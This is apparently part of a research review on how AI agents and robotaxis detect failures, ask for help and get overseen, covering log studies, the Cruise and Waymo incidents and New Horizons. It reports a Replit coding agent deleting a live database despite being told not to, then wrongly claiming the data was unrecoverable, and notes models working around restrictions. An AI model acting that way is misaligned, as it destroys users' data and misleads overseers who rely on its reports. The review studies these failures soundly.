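The agent always had a record showing that the better tool had worked in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. In the main condition, the previous run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the record and that run's result, and chose a tool for the next run.

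The models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time when given the lesson and 0.4 percent of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. In both cases, they had the same record and knew about the same failure. The lesson added no new facts about the tools, so the lesson itself changed the choice.

In one example, two backup tools had worked in 85 and 54 percent of past runs. After the better tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run if the first fails. This is reasonable advice for recovering from an error, but in the next session the agent applied it to its first choice and started with the worse tool, which raised the chance of failure from 15 to 46 percent.

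Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39 percent of cases after reading such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was about 4 percentage points instead of 18 when the record stated that failures were independent one-off events. Without that statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool has developed a fault, so switching isn't clearly a mistake.

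A lucky success with the worse tool, by contrast, did little harm. The models chose that tool again only 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent with an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that the instructions for writing lessons differed after successes and failures. After a failure, the model had to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent that in the future, which assumes that there was something to fix.

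Nakayashiki tried two changes to these instructions. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using the same instructions after success and failure, with an option to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1 percent. But every failure in the experiment was temporary, so these changes might make an agent slower to learn that a tool has really broken.

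## Usage logs and incident reports from deployed systems

Logs of real conversations and coding sessions provide some information about how often agents run into problems in ordinary use. Benchmarks can't measure this because their results depend on which faults researchers chose to include. For rare and serious failures, the best evidence comes from investigations by companies and regulators.

### Friction in ordinary conversations

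Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, measured how often people ran into problems in 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from late April and early May 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote questions, and Anthropic had a language model answer them for each conversation. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only totals for groups of similar conversations.

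They defined friction as any event that slows a user's progress toward a goal. It includes wrong answers, unmet expectations, misunderstandings and repeated requests for clarification, so it is broader than a mismatch. The model also labeled the main cause of the friction, the user's response, and whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to something useful, such as a better answer or a clearer request.

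The model found friction in 49.7 percent of conversations. The assistant alone caused 38.6 percent of these cases, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted. The user alone caused 19.4 percent, nearly always by leaving out necessary details. Both contributed to the other 42.0 percent, typically when the user made a vague request and the assistant misinterpreted it.

These figures are less exact than they look. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from a public collection, and the model's first answers matched their own only 56 percent of the time. They revised the questions until every answer matched, but they checked the final wording on the same ten conversations. They could not check the labels on the Claude conversations.

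### Which repairs worked

In these conversations, users often did the work that a self-monitoring agent would do. They tried to fix the problem in 78.7 percent of conversations with friction, most often by correcting the assistant or supplying something it lacked. The table shows how often friction was productive after different responses.

| User's response | Productive friction |
|---|---|
| Challenged the assistant's reasoning | 81.5% |
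| Asked for a simpler result | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Any question to clear up a possible misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| Any direct correction or added information | 61.8% |

Rewording a request without changing its substance worked less well. The friction was unproductive in 19.8 percent of cases when users changed only the language, and in 40.4 percent when they reworded a request after removing an image. These attempts are close to retries, and the users may have hit a limit that rewording could not overcome.

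The comparison doesn't prove that challenging the assistant works better than rewording. A user can correct a factual error only after noticing it, and usually has to know the right answer, so the problems users corrected may have been easier to solve. The data also doesn't count users who gave up and opened a new conversation as having restarted.

Friction was often productive in difficult work such as debugging software. A third of the topics had high rates of both friction and productive friction, and these topics accounted for 40.8 percent of the tasks with serious consequences. A company that tried to eliminate all friction might also remove some useful questions and corrections.

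### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Shao and colleagues left out Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers it, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The paper measures the length of each turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 40 minutes, long enough for an undetected mistake to spread.

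Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. New users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

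The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as classified by Claude.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
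| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

The agent asked many of its questions before anything had failed. Users most often interrupted because the agent was working without information it needed, which suggests that it also missed chances to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and the logs don't show what would have happened if it had continued instead of stopping.

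Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that interventions fell because the agent and its users had improved, rather than because people were paying less attention.

### Failures that leave no complaint

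It can be easy to miss a failure in a log if the user didn't notice it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such cases in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They labeled the conversations using a language model much more capable than the ones in the conversations. It found failures in 63 percent of the conversations. In 79 percent of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, while 12 percent were visible and 9 percent were mixed. A company that looked only for complaints and corrections would miss most of the failures.

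In one common type of failure, the assistant answered a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that the user didn't object. In another, it gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

The 79 percent figure partly reflects the length of the conversations. In 63 percent of them, the user sent only one message, so could not complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50 percent of the total. The most common type, an abrupt and unexplained ending, is also hard to interpret because satisfied users often leave without commenting too.

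Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell substantially, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. That second result is weak evidence about current users, because all 2,000 conversations had a single message and no real user read the new answers.

Agents that act can leave even less trace of their mistakes. For example, most of the Limbo runs with a duplicated action would look like successes in a company's logs.

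### A robotaxi that moved too soon

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped in less than two seconds.

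Cruise's software could respond to a collision by pulling out of traffic to reduce the risk of another crash. The car's sensors had a poor view of the area right beside and beneath it, and its collision detector classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at speeds of up to 7.7 miles per hour.

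The maneuver ended when the software detected a different mismatch. One wheel was spinning much faster than the car was moving, because the woman's body was holding the car back. The software stopped the car without identifying the cause. If it hadn't stopped, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Stopping limited the harm from the software's earlier confident but wrong diagnosis, which supports Anderson and Perlis's case for responding to problems that an agent can't explain.

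The car had other evidence against its diagnosis. It had been tracking a pedestrian until a fraction of a second before the impact, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. A check that required the software to account for every recently tracked person before moving would have found a mismatch.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and suggests that Cruise's designers may have been reacting to criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. Waiting would have been the better choice even if the car was unlikely to have trapped a pedestrian. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, a car should wait if the chance that someone is underneath is above about one in 10,000.

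Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It said a car with the updated software would have stayed stopped after this collision, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by waiting for human confirmation. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi fleet there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car would first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed, and wait there for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

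This arrangement relied on a person answering promptly. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon but caused its cars no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

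Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well.

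The failures still had serious effects. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and cars that blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The authority describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing indicates that this is roughly the number of stops, and that some cars stopped more than once.

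Emergency workers who wanted a car moved also had to wait for Waymo's staff. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

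### How a shared cause overwhelms the staff

A company can have plenty of staff for ordinary faults and far too few for a power cut. Suppose four remote assistants support 120 cars, and each car needs help about once every two hours, independently of the others. The assistants then get about one request a minute. Each request takes two minutes to answer on average, so two of the four assistants are busy at a typical moment.

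Suppose a power cut makes 60 cars ask for help at the same time. The four assistants together can answer only two requests a minute, so the last car waits 28 minutes. Ordinary requests from the other cars join the back of the queue, and the assistants need about 45 minutes to catch up.

The queue lasts even longer if each car reaches another dark signal five minutes after it gets an answer and sends a new request. At two answers a minute, only about ten of the 60 cars can be driving at any time. The other 50 are stopped at intersections, and the queue won't clear until the power returns or the company takes cars off the road.

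| Situation | Average wait before an assistant responds |
|---|---|
| Independent faults | 10 seconds |
| 60 cars ask once, all together | 13 minutes |
| 60 cars ask at every dark signal | 23 minutes at each signal |

The first figure comes from a standard queueing formula for requests that arrive at random. By the same formula, ten or more cars would need help at once only 0.3 percent of the time. The company would therefore have no reason to expect a queue of 60 based on its records from normal days.

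To respond to all 60 cars immediately, the company would need 60 assistants, most of whom would normally have nothing to do. It would be cheaper to recognize that the requests have the same cause, have one assistant confirm that the power is out in a district, and use that answer for every car there. Waymo has since made changes of this kind. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark an area as having a blackout, which reduces the number of requests. However, a wrong answer would now affect every car in the area instead of one.

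A car could also take the length of the queue into account. Asking from the middle of a lane is reasonable if the answer will come in 10 seconds, but the car should first find somewhere to park if it will take 23 minutes.

### A spacecraft that could afford to wait

A car stopped at an intersection isn't in a safe state, because it can block an ambulance. Spacecraft can often wait more safely. On July 4, 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, compressing stored data while saving the flyby commands overloaded its main computer. The probe's monitoring software detected that the computer wasn't keeping up as expected, switched to a backup computer and put the probe into safe mode, in which it stopped its scientific work and sent engineers information about its condition.

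NASA lost contact with the New Horizons probe for 81 minutes. Engineers waited about nine hours for a reply to each message they sent it. They traced the problem to the timing of their earlier commands, found no damage to the craft, and returned it to normal scientific work on July 7. It flew past Pluto as planned a week later.

The probe could wait because it was already on course and had nothing nearby to hit. Its software only had to keep the craft healthy and pointed so that it could communicate with Earth, which the satellite in Anderson and Perlis's story failed to do. The software didn't need to diagnose the fault. The probe still missed some observations while it waited, and it could have missed many more if the failure had happened during the flyby.

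### A coding agent that deleted a database

Software agents can often wait as safely as New Horizons did, but they don't always. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make more changes without permission. According to messages Lemkin published, the agent queried a database and got empty results where it expected records. It then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies.

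The empty results could have come from a faulty query, a connection to the wrong database or a real loss of data. The agent could have run another query to narrow down the cause, or stopped and asked Lemkin, and neither would have changed any data. Instead, it took a destructive step before establishing that anything was wrong with the records.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This isn't good evidence of what caused the error, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its actions even when the explanation is false. The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. A handler who relies only on an agent's own account of a failure may therefore choose the wrong repair.

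Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate the databases used for development from those that hold live data. This separation protects live data even when the agent misjudges an unexpected result. But it must also withstand an agent that tries to bypass it, since Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

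### What the handler knows

An agent that waits for a person's answer can still get a wrong one. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

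The car had been right to stop, and asking for help made its behavior worse. The board hasn't yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Some guarantees, including KnowNo's, assume that the person who is asked is always right, but that person may have a worse view than someone at the scene.

If the assistant had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would have waited a little longer, whereas the wrong "No" put children at risk. A system could allow for this difference by acting on a single answer when it would make the car more cautious, but requiring a second check before letting the car proceed.

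In the Cruise collision, the remote staff had information that didn't reach the people who needed it. Koopman notes that the staff could almost immediately see and hear what was happening, including part of the dragging. Three minutes after the impact, the car sent them a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise's incident team, working from the remote staff's description, rated the event a minor collision. More than six hours passed before the company's crisis team got a clear message that the car had moved with the woman underneath. The investigation reports contain no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander did.

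### Approval by habit

A handler who gets many harmless requests may stop examining them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times a month, and five of the requests would do harm. A handler who approves everything without reading will be right 99 percent of the time. The handler may not learn of the five mistakes for weeks, so most of their experience will suggest that reading the requests is a waste of time.

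Logs can't be used to measure how often people approve actions carelessly, because careful and careless approvals look the same. Anthropic's figures don't resolve this either. Experienced users of Claude Code skipped approvals more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so many were still watching. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because the extra work might not make the agent safer.

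Another option is for the agent to ask only when an action can't be reversed. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified 0.8 percent as irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask once every 125 actions on average, which might leave its handler enough time to consider each request properly. But the agent would need to identify irreversible actions reliably, and some reversible ones, such as taking a hospital's website offline, can do harm before anyone reverses them.

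### The people behind driverless cars

A passenger in a robotaxi usually can't tell whether the car solved a problem alone or with a person's help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop or operate autonomous vehicles about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven relied on such staff and that none would disclose how often the staff stepped in.

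Remote assistants generally answer questions, approve maneuvers or suggest what the car should do, while its software does the driving. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. About half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, including in the Philippines, and hold a local driver's license instead of an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk but presents no evidence comparing their mistakes with those of Waymo's other assistants.

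Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. With the same number on duty, 829 cars asking for help at once would have meant almost 12 requests per assistant, even if no other city needed help.

Markey's office also compared the delay in sending information between a car and its assistant. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These delays matter if an assistant must react to moving traffic. During the power cut, however, cars waited for minutes because too few people were free to answer, so a faster connection would hardly have helped.

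The companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus case casts doubt on this, as the office's report points out. A car that asks because it is unsure what it is seeing may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

The missing intervention figures also make it harder to judge the cars themselves. If a car gets past an obstacle after a remote assistant suggests a route, its trip record may look the same as if it had replanned alone. So a high rate of completed trips could reflect capable software, attentive staff or both.

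### From single incidents to rates

One case is enough to show that a car can misdiagnose a collision and make an injury worse, or that a remote assistant can overrule a car's correct decision to stop. Calculating how often such errors happen also requires the number of times the same situation ended well.

The data from the power cut come closest to including both numbers. If all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, the rate would have been under 23 per 100 signals crossed. The real rate must be lower because some stops had other causes, but Waymo hasn't published how many. The safety regulator reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. Cruise identified these reports itself, and the regulator's summary doesn't include how far Cruise's cars had driven.

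The count of failures can also be incomplete. Cruise had to report the 2023 collision to the regulator within a day and again within ten days, and Koopman found that neither report mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise acknowledged that one of the state's reasons was a failure to disclose what had happened. Koopman advises readers to assume that even the later investigation reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, because Cruise commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust.

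Successful recoveries rarely produce a report. If a car stops for a school bus, asks for help, gets the right answer and waits, nobody investigates. A collection of incident reports will therefore contain many cases where asking for help failed and very few where it worked, even if it nearly always works.
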